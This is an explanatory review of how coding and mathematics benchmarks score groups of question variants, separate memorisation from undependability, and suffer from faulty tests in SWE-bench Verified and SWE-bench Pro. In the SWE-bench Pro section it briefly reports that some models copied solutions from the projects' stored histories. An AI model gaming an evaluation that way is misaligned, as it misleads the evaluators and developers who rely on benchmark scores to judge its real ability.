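In *Turbulence*, Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson (2023) tested this directly, taking the idea from the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues. They wrote 60 question templates with gaps for numbers or characters. One is for a function that adds up the even integers in a list "from index p1 to index p2, both inclusive", where an index is a position in the list. Setting p1 and p2 to 1 and 8 gives one question, and setting them to 100 and 200 gives another. Each template has 100 sets of values, so the benchmark has 60 groups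 of 100 questions, which they call neighbourhoods.

The tests and a reference solution contain the same gaps as the questions. To count as correct, a program must be valid Python, pass all the fixed tests and give the same results as the reference solution on random inputs. The evaluator therefore applies an all-or-nothing check to each answer before considering the group.

The 2023 paper tests five models, each with five attempts per question at temperature 0 and five more at the model's default temperature. At its default temperature, GPT-4 wrote a correct program on 82% of attempts, but only 8 of the 60 templates had all 500 of their programs right. For another 32 templates, at least 90% but not all of the programs were right.

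The journal version from 2025, by Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, extends this to 22 models and 1.32 million programs. It gives each model three scores on each template:

- accuracy score: the share of all 500 programs that are correct
- correctness-potential score: pass@5, averaged over the 100 questions
- consistent-correctness score: pass^5, averaged over the same questions

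None of these requires a model to get the whole group right. To measure that, the researchers sort the templates into four categories. The first column of counts below is the strictest, and dividing each count in it by 60 gives family pass^5.

| | Temperature | Correct programs | All 500 right | Some wrong, but every question solved at least once | Some right, but at least one question never solved | All 500 wrong |
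|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 84.3% | 26 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | default | 83.8% | 13 | 26 | 19 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 83.4% | 27 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | default | 83.9% | 18 | 11 | 29 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0 | 79.5% | 27 | 0 | 28 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | default | 78.2% | 7 | 28 | 22 | 3 |

Raising GPT-4o's temperature halved the number of perfect templates but hardly changed its accuracy. At temperature 0, the five attempts at a question are nearly identical, so the model has to get little more than 100 different programs right for a perfect template. At the default temperature, it has to write a correct program 500 times. A model with a 99.9% chance of success on each program would get at least one of the 500 wrong about 39% of the time. The number of perfect templates therefore mostly measures rare mistakes, and evaluators should compare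 it only between models tested the same way.

The number of templates with a question that the model never solved changed much less for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Honarvar and colleagues consider these templates the most revealing, since they could mean that a model can solve a problem in general but fails on particular values. They give two examples.

In one template, the task is to sum the first p positive multiples of a number. With p = 51, a small version of Meta's CodeLlama wrote a correct program on all five attempts. With p = 56, it was wrong on all five, because its program added up the multiples no larger than 56 instead of the first 56 multiples. In the other example, a function must count the rectangular blocks of exactly p entries in a grid of numbers. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, was right on all five attempts for p = 107 and wrong on all five for p = 111, where one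 of its programs left zeros out of the count.

Neither example shows that the number caused the failure. CodeLlama ran at temperature 0, where five identical failures are little more evidence than one. Llama ran at its default temperature, so its attempts did differ. But if it misread this problem half the time, whatever the number, then among 100 questions it would by chance get about three right on all five attempts and about three others wrong on all five. More attempts at p = 107 and p = 111 would show whether the number matters, but the 2023 paper states that the budget allowed only five rounds.

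Other failures do follow a pattern. Models often went wrong when a range of positions started at zero, or when its two ends were the same or next to each other. When asked for the positive integers from position 1 to position 7, both exclusive, Claude 3.5 Haiku included position 1. In another template, the task is to count the subsets of size p in a set. For p above 60, most models wrote programs that ran out of time or memory because they built the subsets one by one to count them. GPT-4o did this for p = 90, although a single call to a standard Python function would have given the count.

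These cases weaken the argument that questions from one template "should be equally easy or difficult to solve". The researchers chose some of the values by hand because they were edge cases. Building every subset also works when there are few of them. Finding edge cases is useful, since software testers look for them too, but a model that fails only on edge cases has a more ordinary weakness than one that can handle 51 but not 56.

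On 19 of the 60 templates, none of the 22 models got all 500 programs right at either temperature. On one of those 19, every model at both temperatures solved some questions but never solved at least one. When all the models fail somewhere in the same group, the most likely causes are an unusually hard question or a faulty test. Two experienced programmers had checked the benchmark by solving one question from each template, which led the researchers to reword ten templates and correct the tests or reference solutions of ten. The programmers did not solve the other 99 questions in each group, so a mistake that affects only certain values could have gone unnoticed.

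ReCode, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), also groups programming problems, but its variants all have the same right answer. It takes problems from HumanEval and a similar benchmark and changes them in about 30 ways, such as rewording the description, renaming the function or altering the layout of code that the model has to complete. The evaluator makes several variants of a problem with the same kind of change, and the model gets credit only if it writes a passing program for every variant.

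A model that has memorised the solution to a HumanEval problem could therefore pass many of ReCode's groups. But ReCode can reuse HumanEval's tests, while Turbulence needs tests that adapt to each question. People who checked a sample of ReCode's variants judged that over 90% kept the original meaning. If as many as one in ten changed the meaning, about 41% of groups of five would contain at least one faulty variant.

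### When the tests are wrong

The main objection to requiring a program to pass every test is that a correct program can fail because of a single bad test. SWE-bench Verified was supposed to solve this problem. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, the company reports a second look at 138 of the 500. These were the tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

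- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the repair that the task description did not mention.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

In one task, the model must make a diagram-drawing tool read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function the human programmer happened to create. If a model's repair works but uses another name, the import fails and so do the tests. In another task, the original programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once. The description covers only one of them but the tests cover all three, so a model that repairs the fault it was told about can still fail. Partial credit like that in APPS would help in this second case, but not in the first, where the failed import stops the tests before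 they run the repair.

The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so the error rate is at least that high even if the 362 tasks OpenAI did not audit are all sound. The *SWE-bench Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier error-rate estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found far fewer wrongly rejected programs. Maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 31 repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and would have accepted a repair on only one of those tasks. But OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, and bad tests are bound to be common among those. METR also asked whether a maintainer would accept the repair into the project, which is a higher standard than whether it works, so a repair that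 worked but was badly written would not have counted as wrongly rejected.

Conversely, METR's main finding is that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed every test. This estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency, as they also rejected 32% of a sample of human repairs that the projects had adopted. They objected to some of the AI repairs for their style, and to others for not fixing the fault or for breaking something else. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

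Press replied to OpenAI on Hacker News that all benchmarks eventually become saturated, and that this one still had room for models below the top score. A commenter asked how any model could score almost 94% if so many tests rejected correct programs. If the 82 tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so a model with 93.9% must have passed at least 50 or so of them.

Part of the answer may be that an overly specific test rejects many, but not all, correct repairs, and a model might guess the name that the test requires. OpenAI's more troubling explanation is that models have seen the original repairs during training. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that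 introduced it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some original repairs when prompted.

If so, a bad test lowers scores and also favors a model that has memorized the human solution over one that produces an equally good repair of its own. Another commenter sensibly concluded that a model scoring 90% is surely better than one scoring 40%, but that a difference between 90% and 93% could be due to memorization.

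OpenAI's February post recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. A day later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported on a Claude-assisted audit of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The most common fault was overly lenient tests. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one. Another test required the wrong answer, "false", when checking whether 3 "is not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4.

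OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro itself. It reports that an automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 27.4% of them broken, while software engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Overly strict tests were again among the main faults, but the engineers also named tests that checked too little as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The score is therefore hard to interpret, because some correct programs fail and some incomplete ones pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

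OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. It says many of the faults arose because the tests came from open-source projects, where programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion that is not given to the model.

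## Mathematics benchmarks: the same problem with different numbers

Mathematics benchmarks use templates much as Turbulence does for programming, but also to guard against memorized answers. Contest problems and their solutions are easy to find online, so a model may have seen a test problem in training and remembered the answer. Changing a number usually changes the answer, so remembering the old one no longer helps. Unlike in UTMath, the model solves every version itself, so it can also fail by making an arithmetic mistake.

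### From a fixed problem to a template

Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, start from a contest problem that asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1. The region is four squares standing on their corners, one in each quarter of the plane. Each square has diagonals of length 2 and therefore an area of 2, so the answer is 8.

The template replaces the number 1 with a variable, a: ||x| − a| + ||y| − a| ≤ a. Each of the four squares now has diagonals of length 2a and an area of 2a², so the answer is 8a². That is 32 when a is 2 and 72 when a is 3, so a model that has only memorized "8" is right only when a is 1.

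Building a template takes four steps:

1. Choose which constants can change without changing the method of solution.
2. Give each one a range of allowed values.
3. Work out the answer as a function of the variables, and check it by hand.
4. Draw values from the ranges, and put them into both the question and the answer.

Here are four more of the paper's templates:

| Original problem | What changes | Answer | Original answer |
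|---|---|---|---|
| Two cyclists 45 miles apart ride towards each other at 18 and 12 miles an hour. How far from the first one's home do they meet? | The speeds become s and 30 − s | 1.5s | 27 |
| How many perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5? | The divisor becomes q, a prime from 3 to 13 | 44 ÷ q, rounded down | 8 |
| In a lottery with four numbers drawn from ten, how likely is the grand prize, given that a player has won something? | The ten becomes N, from 10 to 20 | (3N − 11)(N − 4) + 2 | 116 |
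| What is the acute angle between lines with slopes 1/3 and 2? | The slopes become m and (1 + m) ÷ (1 − m) | Always 45° | 45° |

(The lottery problem asks for the numerator and denominator of the probability added together, so that the answer is a whole number.)

The range of values allowed for each variable has to be chosen carefully. In the cycling problem, the speeds always add up to 30 and s is always even, which keeps the answer a whole number. Other values would test the same idea with messier arithmetic. Some problems have no constant that can change, and Yao and colleagues could make templates for only 37 of the 40 problems in one contest, and for 24 of 30 and 25 of 30 in two others.

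In the last row of the table, the two slopes change together and the angle stays the same, so a model that remembers "45" passes every version. Three of the 11 templates the paper prints from this contest have a constant answer.

### Functional MATH and the "reasoning gap"

In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to score such variants in groups. They worked on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems with 5,000 test questions. For each problem, they wrote code that draws new values, writes the question and computes the answer. Running all this code once produces a new version of the benchmark, which they call a snapshot. They published three snapshots and kept the code secret.

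They rewrote 2,060 problems, enough to include every problem that any of their 13 models had solved in its original form. They then defined two measures:

- functional accuracy = the share of problems that a model solves in the original form and in all three snapshots
- reasoning gap = (accuracy on the originals − functional accuracy) ÷ accuracy on the originals

Functional accuracy is a group score for groups of four. GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the original problems (26.0%), but it solved only 541 in all four versions (10.8%), a gap of 58%. That was the smallest gap of any model, and the largest was 80%. GPT-4's gap would have been larger without the 239 problems among those 541 that could not be varied. Of the roughly 1,060 problems that did change and that GPT-4 solved in their original version, it solved all four versions of 302, a gap of about 72%.

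A model that has memorised nothing can still have a large gap, because the gap compares one right answer with four. If a model has a 70% chance of solving any version of any problem, its gap will be 30% with one snapshot, 51% with two and 66% with three. Srivastava and colleagues, however, describe a gap of zero as true reasoning and a gap of 100% as full memorisation.

The published gaps are instead close to their final size with one snapshot and rise only slightly with the second and third. Occasional slips therefore can't explain most of the fall, and GPT-4 really was failing new versions of many problems it had just solved.

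Memorisation is one possible reason the models did worse on the new versions, but they also had to answer without being prompted to write out their working. That lowers scores more when an answer has to be calculated than when it can be recalled. The researchers expected better prompting to shrink the gap.

Some of the new versions were also faulty or much harder than the originals. One problem involves multiplying the results of two spinners, the first with "four equal sections" labelled 2, 3, 4 and 5. The code printed in the paper can add several more labels to that spinner without changing the stated number of sections. It can also generate questions about products with as many as ten digits, rather than the two-digit products in the original. GPT-4 answered "NO SOLUTION" to all three snapshots, which is a reasonable reply when a spinner has four sections and seven labels, but Srivastava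 and colleagues took it as a sign that GPT-4's right answer to the original was spurious.

### Three versions from a homework system

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UGMathBench*, found a ready-made supply of templates. Their university's online homework system gives students different numbers to stop them copying from one another. The researchers took 5,062 undergraduate problems from it, in subjects from arithmetic to abstract algebra, and generated three versions of each. They report four figures:

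- average accuracy (AAcc) = the mean of the accuracies on the three versions
- effective accuracy (EAcc) = the share of problems solved in all three versions
- reasoning gap (Δ) = average accuracy − effective accuracy
- robustness efficiency (RE) = reasoning gap ÷ effective accuracy

These are the results for five of the 23 models, in percent:

| | Average accuracy | Effective accuracy | Reasoning gap | Robustness efficiency |
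|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-mini | 68.0 | 56.3 | 11.7 | 20.8 |
| Mistral Large | 56.0 | 45.0 | 11.0 | 24.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.5 | 37.0 | 12.5 | 33.7 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 37.6 | 24.3 | 13.3 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek MoE 16B | 5.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 196.6 |

Xu and colleagues use "reasoning gap" differently from Srivastava and colleagues, who compare the score on the original problems with a group score that includes new ones. Xu and colleagues compare two ways of scoring the same answers, so their gap is the drop in score from requiring all three answers to be right. This gap would exist even if no model had ever seen any of the problems.

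The gap is also hard to compare between models. DeepSeek MoE has the smallest gap in the table because it answers so few questions correctly. It has the worst robustness efficiency for the same reason, since calculating that figure involves dividing by a very small number. Effective accuracy is easier to interpret. o1-mini solved all three versions of 56.3% of problems, compared with the roughly 31% expected if its errors had fallen on questions at random (the independence baseline). It therefore tends to get all versions of a problem right or all of them wrong.

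Xu and colleagues examined 100 problems on which o1-mini had failed at least once, and it had failed all three versions of 56. Since the sample contained 231 wrong answers, it must have failed two versions of 19 problems and one version of the other 25. Most of the wrong answers seem to come from problems it couldn't do, although some questions were unanswerable because the conversion from the homework system had left out information. The researchers estimate that such questions make up 2.7% of the benchmark. Calculation mistakes were the most common cause of error.

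To see how leaked questions affect the gap, the researchers trained a small Llama model on part of one version of the test. The gap rose from 3.4 points with 5% of that version leaked to 4.6 with 20% leaked. This is a weak signal, since the ordinary chat version of the same model has a gap of 7.6 points. Comparing accuracy across the versions is a more direct check, and o1-mini's scores on the three versions differ by less than 0.1 points.

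### University contest problems

In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) collected 522 problems from the Putnam, a difficult contest for North American undergraduates, and wrote code to vary 100 of them. In one problem, a spiral grows on a grid whose coordinates run up to 2,011, and the solver has to count the points where the spiral can never end. The variant changes 2,011 to 4,680, which raises the answer from 10,053 to 23,398.

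Only 37 of the 100 variations change a constant like this. The other 63 rename the variables and reword the text, so the original answer is still right. A drop in accuracy on those 63 can show that a model depended on familiar wording, but a model that recognises the problem can still get it right by recalling the original answer.

Gulati and colleagues averaged accuracy over five snapshots and didn't require a model to solve every version of a problem, so stricter marking doesn't explain the falls in accuracy. GPT-4o lost 36% of its accuracy on the variations, and a version of DeepSeek R1 lost 37.5%. For o1-preview, the best model tested, the paper reports a relative fall of 46.8% in its summary but 17% in its results.

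The researchers also trained a model until it had memorised the originals. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the variations, so the gap widened from 11 points to 47. Some of the improvement on the variations may also have come from recall, since most of the answers were unchanged.

### Loose and strict scores in VAR-MATH

*VAR-MATH* reports both an average and a group score, so readers can separate the two effects. Its problems come from three US school contests: the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC23) and the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME24 and AIME25). Each template produces up to five variants.

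The researchers wanted to check models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In other work, such training had raised mathematics scores even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers, so they suspected that some of the gains came from familiarity with the tests.

They had each of the smaller models answer every question 16 times. To score a problem, they draw one of the 16 answers to each variant at random and mark the set, then repeat this many times and average the results. Statisticians call this kind of resampling a bootstrap. It gives two scores:

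- loose score = the average share of variants answered correctly
- strict score = the share of draws in which every variant is right

Multiplying the model's success rates on a problem's variants would give almost the same strict score, but the repeated draws also show how much the score varies.

### New numbers or stricter marking?

The paper mainly compares accuracy on the original problems with the strict score on the variants. For the six models with about seven billion parameters, the average relative drop was 47.9% on AMC23, 58.8% on AIME24 and 72.9% on AIME25. Yao and colleagues conclude that some of these models rely on shortcuts tied to particular numbers.

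But two things change in that comparison. The numbers are new, and the model now has to give up to five right answers to earn what one right answer earned before. The loose score changes only the numbers, so it splits the fall in two:

- original − strict = (original − loose) + (loose − strict)

The first part is the fall due to new numbers, and the second is the fall due to stricter marking. The table gives scores as percentages and falls in percentage points.

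| | Original | Loose | Strict | Fall from new numbers | Fall from stricter marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AMC23** | | | | | |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 14.2 | 20.7 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 11.2 | 17.6 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 | 6.6 | 15.9 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 100.0 | 98.2 | 93.4 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
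| **AIME24** | | | | | |
| Light-R1-7B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 23.8 | 0.2 | 16.8 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 91.8 | 89.0 | 78.1 | 2.8 | 10.9 |
| **AIME25** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 61.3 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 93.4 | 87.0 | 76.7 | 6.4 | 10.3 |

Skywork's score falls by 16.9 points on AMC23, and 15.0 of those come from stricter marking. The remaining 1.9 points could easily be variation between runs, since its score on the original test has a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The result gives almost no reason to think Skywork had memorised the contest.

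Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, by contrast, loses 14.2 points from the new numbers alone, more than a third of its original score. It still gets 22.7% of the variants right, but it almost never gets every variant of a problem right, so scoring each problem's variants as a group removes most of its remaining score.

Separating the two parts also changes the overall result. Averaging the relative falls of the same six models for each score gives:

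| | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original to strict | 47.9% | 58.8% | 72.9% |
| Original to loose | 15% | 16% | 14% |

New numbers lower scores by about the same amount on all three contests. The strict score falls further on harder contests because a model with a lower chance of solving each variant has a much lower chance of solving all five. The steeper fall therefore doesn't show that the models relied more on memory when the problems were harder.

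To test memorisation, evaluators should therefore compare accuracy on the originals with average accuracy on the variants. The strict score tests dependability, meaning whether someone can count on the model to solve this type of problem whatever the numbers are. A model can be undependable without having memorised anything. If it has a 90% chance of solving any version, including the original, it will score 90% on both the originals and the loose score, but only 59% on the strict score.

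The strict score doesn't show why a model is undependable. The model might always fail when the variable a takes a certain value, or it might fail any version now and then. It would be useful to compare the score with pass^5 on the original problem, but the paper doesn't report that figure. If it were also 59%, changing the numbers would not have made it any harder for the model to repeat a success.

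### Is the comparison fair to the models?

Comparing the original score with the loose score tests for memorisation only if the new numbers are as easy as the old ones. Contest authors pick numbers that work out neatly, and numbers generated from a template may not always do so. The results of the four large models give slight evidence of this problem. New numbers lowered their scores by 2.8 to 4.8 points on AIME24 and by 6.3 to 6.9 on AIME25. If memorisation were the cause, we would expect a larger drop on AIME24, because its problems had been public for a year longer. But the difference is only about one problem in 30, so it could be chance.

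Other features of *VAR-MATH* make the drop in scores from changing the numbers look smaller than it is. Several of the ranges for the new numbers include the original value, so one of the five variants can be the original problem. The problems without templates also seem to have stayed in the test. The 24 templates for AIME24 could produce at most 120 variants, but the new version has 126 questions, which is the total you would get if the other six problems were included unchanged.

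The results are also weak evidence that reinforcement learning causes these falls in score. On AMC23, Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, the base model that the researchers compare with the trained ones, had the largest relative fall when the numbers changed (38.5%). The five trained models of that size lost between 2.6% and 17.0%, so the training didn't make them more dependent on that contest's original numbers.

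### New stories for old numbers

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the numbers and changes the story. It started from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems that most leading models had nearly mastered. Language models wrote new stories around the same calculation, so a problem about bacteria infecting people might become one about a rumour spreading. Two people then checked each variant.

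The researchers also applied this method to GSM-Symbolic, an earlier benchmark that turns GSM8K problems into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. They ran each model at least five times per question and averaged the results rather than requiring it to solve every variant. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original GSM8K, in percentage points. The average covers 12 models, two of them at two reasoning settings.

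| | Paraphrase | New story | New names and numbers | New story, names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.2 | −4.0 | −2.4 | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −1.1 | −6.8 | −3.4 | −9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.8 | −3.5 | −0.9 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | −0.1 | −2.6 | −1.3 | −7.6 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | −2.3 | −4.5 | −5.2 | −11.8 |

New stories lowered scores more on average than new numbers did, even though a new story left the calculation and the answer unchanged. But the size of the falls depends partly on how the researchers chose the variants. They gave each new story to three older models and discarded many of those on which all three agreed, because these were probably too easy. They did not filter the original problems this way. With the filter at its strictest setting, the average relative fall rises to about 28%.

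Some variants also need an extra step. In one version, a shopper spends "all but $11" of $1,100. In another, she has 1% of her money left, so the solver must first calculate the $11. Singh and colleagues found that the models often lost track of such indirect conditions, and that mixing cents and dollars led to errors of scale.

Each new story in *GSM-SEM* keeps the original answer, so a model that recalls that answer is still marked correct. The study's best evidence of memorisation came from faulty variants that the researchers later removed. In some of these, the numbers had changed by mistake, which made the listed answer wrong, but models still gave it, evidently because they were recalling the original problem.

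Hou, Xiao and colleagues, in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, select for difficulty more openly. Their system, MaSTer, keeps rewriting a problem until the model gets it wrong, checking each time that the meaning is the same. This kind of stress test finds weak points, but it can't estimate how often a model would fail on ordinary variants.

### Do stronger models still show a gap?

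The best models in these studies lost fewer points when the numbers changed, but they still lost some. On AMC23, the four large models in *VAR-MATH* lost less than two points with new numbers. On the much easier problems of GSM-Symbolic, GPT-5 lost 1.3 points, but the newer GPT-5.1 lost 5.2 at the same reasoning setting, so progress has not been steady.

Models can struggle with variants of a problem again when the problems are harder. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on reworded theorems. On a difficult set, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%, every model scored at least 17% on the paper's measure of sensitivity to rewording. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, were the least sensitive, though such reasoning made no consistent difference on easier theorems.

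None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026, which Kelly and colleagues tested on newly written questions. The models could not have recalled published answers to these questions, so the main issue is dependability. The benchmark has 40 groups of questions on arithmetic, sorting and other rule-based tasks. On its strictest score, family pass^4, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% and two Gemini 4 models scored 97.5%, so the best models have almost no gap left on elementary tasks of this kind. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83.3%, and GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, scored 30.0%.

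## Easy questions, asked repeatedly: Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, released *Humanity's First Exam* on 24 November 2026 to measure how reliably models do tasks that most people find easy. Of its 136 question groups, 40 are rule-based tasks that the best models have nearly mastered. More than half of the groups involve pictures, and even the best models still make mistakes on those.

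One published group of questions tests whether a model can identify the colours of letters in a picture of a sentence. In the seed question, the model must name the colour of the second letter of every word. The variants use new pictures and require the colours of each word's third letter, every vowel, or each word's second consonant, so they test the same skill but have different right answers.

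### Choosing the questions

Kelly and colleagues began with social media posts in which people had shared elementary mistakes by new models. From these posts, public lists of failures and school-level reasoning exams, they assembled 500 trial questions and identified 23 separate skills. They then wrote new questions in five stages:

1. **Seeds.** They wrote questions that each test one skill, and gave each question four times to five models. A seed stayed only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. Reviewers also had to agree that it was simple to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a leading model's failure would look absurd. This produced 321 seeds.
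2. **Variants.** They wrote four variants of each seed, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it in four attempts. For six seeds they could not find four such variants, which left 315 groups of five.
3. **Human check.** Four people tried each seed without a calculator, web search or any other tool. In 64 groups, fewer than three of them got the seed right, and the researchers removed those groups.
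4. **Audit.** They removed a whole group if its seed or at least two of its variants had a fault, such as an ambiguous question, a wrong reference answer or a variant that changed the task. This cut 251 groups to 136.
5. **Trimming.** They dropped one variant from each remaining group. If the audit had found a fault in one, they dropped that one, and otherwise they dropped a redundant variant that models found easy. This left 544 questions in groups of four.

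One wrong answer in 28 attempts was enough to meet the requirement that some model fail, so a variant that models answer correctly 97.5% of the time would be kept about half the time. The benchmark can therefore include questions that a model got wrong only once, as well as questions that models usually get wrong.

The audit removed nearly half of the groups that had passed the human check, although people's answers had revealed few problems. People gave 248 wrong answers to the 315 seed questions, and a reviewer attributed 244 to human error and four to a problem with the question or its reference answer. A likely reason is that the audit also covered the variants, which nobody had tried to solve in the human check.

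Of the final groups, 79 have pictures and 57 are text only. The researchers published 28 groups and kept the other 108 private, so that companies can't train new models on them. Each of the 18 models answered every question six times without tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, checked the answers against the answer key.

### Results for 18 models

The main score is family pass^4, which requires all 16 attempts at a group to succeed. The table gives results for ten of the models, in percent. The last column is the independence baseline, here pass^4 raised to the fourth power.

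| | Single attempts | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 77.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 | 70.1 |
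| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5 | 95.6 | 88.4 | 68.9 | 61.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 | 59.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 | 7.7 |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. Pictures account for much of the shortfall. The top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only groups and between 64% and 89% on groups with pictures.

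Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on the family score. Kelly and colleagues note that such widening is expected, because any failure among the 16 attempts fails the group. The two models' baselines are 31 points apart, so multiplication accounts for the entire 29.4-point gap. The family score is therefore no evidence that Opus has particular trouble repeating a success across variants.

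Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. Their evidence is that each of the twelve best models got at least one of its 16 attempts right in 99.3% to 100% of groups. But this test is very easy to pass, because one correct answer is enough even if the model can never answer the other three questions. With its reasoning switched off, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got only 37.9% of single attempts right but passed this test in 89.2% of groups. The pass@4 score on single questions is a better measure of ability. By that measure, the twelve best models still failed 1.6% to 5.8% of questions after four tries.

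### Repeatable failures and slips

Averaged over the 18 models, repeatable failures and slips contribute about equally to the shortfall in the family score, but the mix differs a lot between models, even at the top of the table. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.1% of questions (about 11) wrong on all four attempts and 2.5% wrong on at least one, so there were very few that it only sometimes got right. GPT-6.2 Sol got slightly fewer questions wrong on all four attempts (1.6%) but more wrong on at least one (4.2%), so most of the questions it missed were ones it sometimes got right.

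Occasional errors lower the score sharply under this rule. A model that gets 23 of its 24 attempts at a group right has an estimated family pass^4 of only 33.3%.

Six attempts per question are enough for an average over 136 groups, but they give little information about any one question. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly will get all six attempts right about 94% of the time, so six attempts usually miss a weakness this rare. A rare failure can also appear by chance in the first few attempts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compares five attempts at each of 5,694 prompts from a safety test with 150 fresh attempts at the same prompts. For one open model, seven prompts that had produced a failure in the five attempts produced none in the 150, and for another there were eight such prompts.

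### Why models fail the same variant

If a model lacked the skill that a group tests, it would tend to fail several of the group's questions, and its family score would be well above the baseline. The twelve best models score only 1.9 to 7.8 points above the baseline, which fits their weak within-group correlations and many near misses. Some of this small excess will come from picture questions being harder than text questions.

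A weak correlation doesn't rule out missing skills, though. Differences in difficulty within a group pull the family score down towards the baseline and can hide a link between the questions. The results across models suggest that such differences are common. In 83 of the 122 groups that at least two models failed, a single question accounted for at least half of all failed attempts. In groups that at least three models failed, the worst question accounted for 61% of failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model had failed a random question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three questions in a combined 11 of 324.

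Overall, the variants were no harder than the seeds. For the top twelve models, pass^4 on seeds and variants differed by at most 4.5 points, and the seed was the worst question in about a quarter of failing groups, as expected by chance. The difficulty came from particular questions, some of them seeds. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, found something similar with a short problem about counting brothers and sisters. They tried four versions with different numbers, 60 times each, and GPT-4's success rate differed sharply between versions that required the same reasoning.

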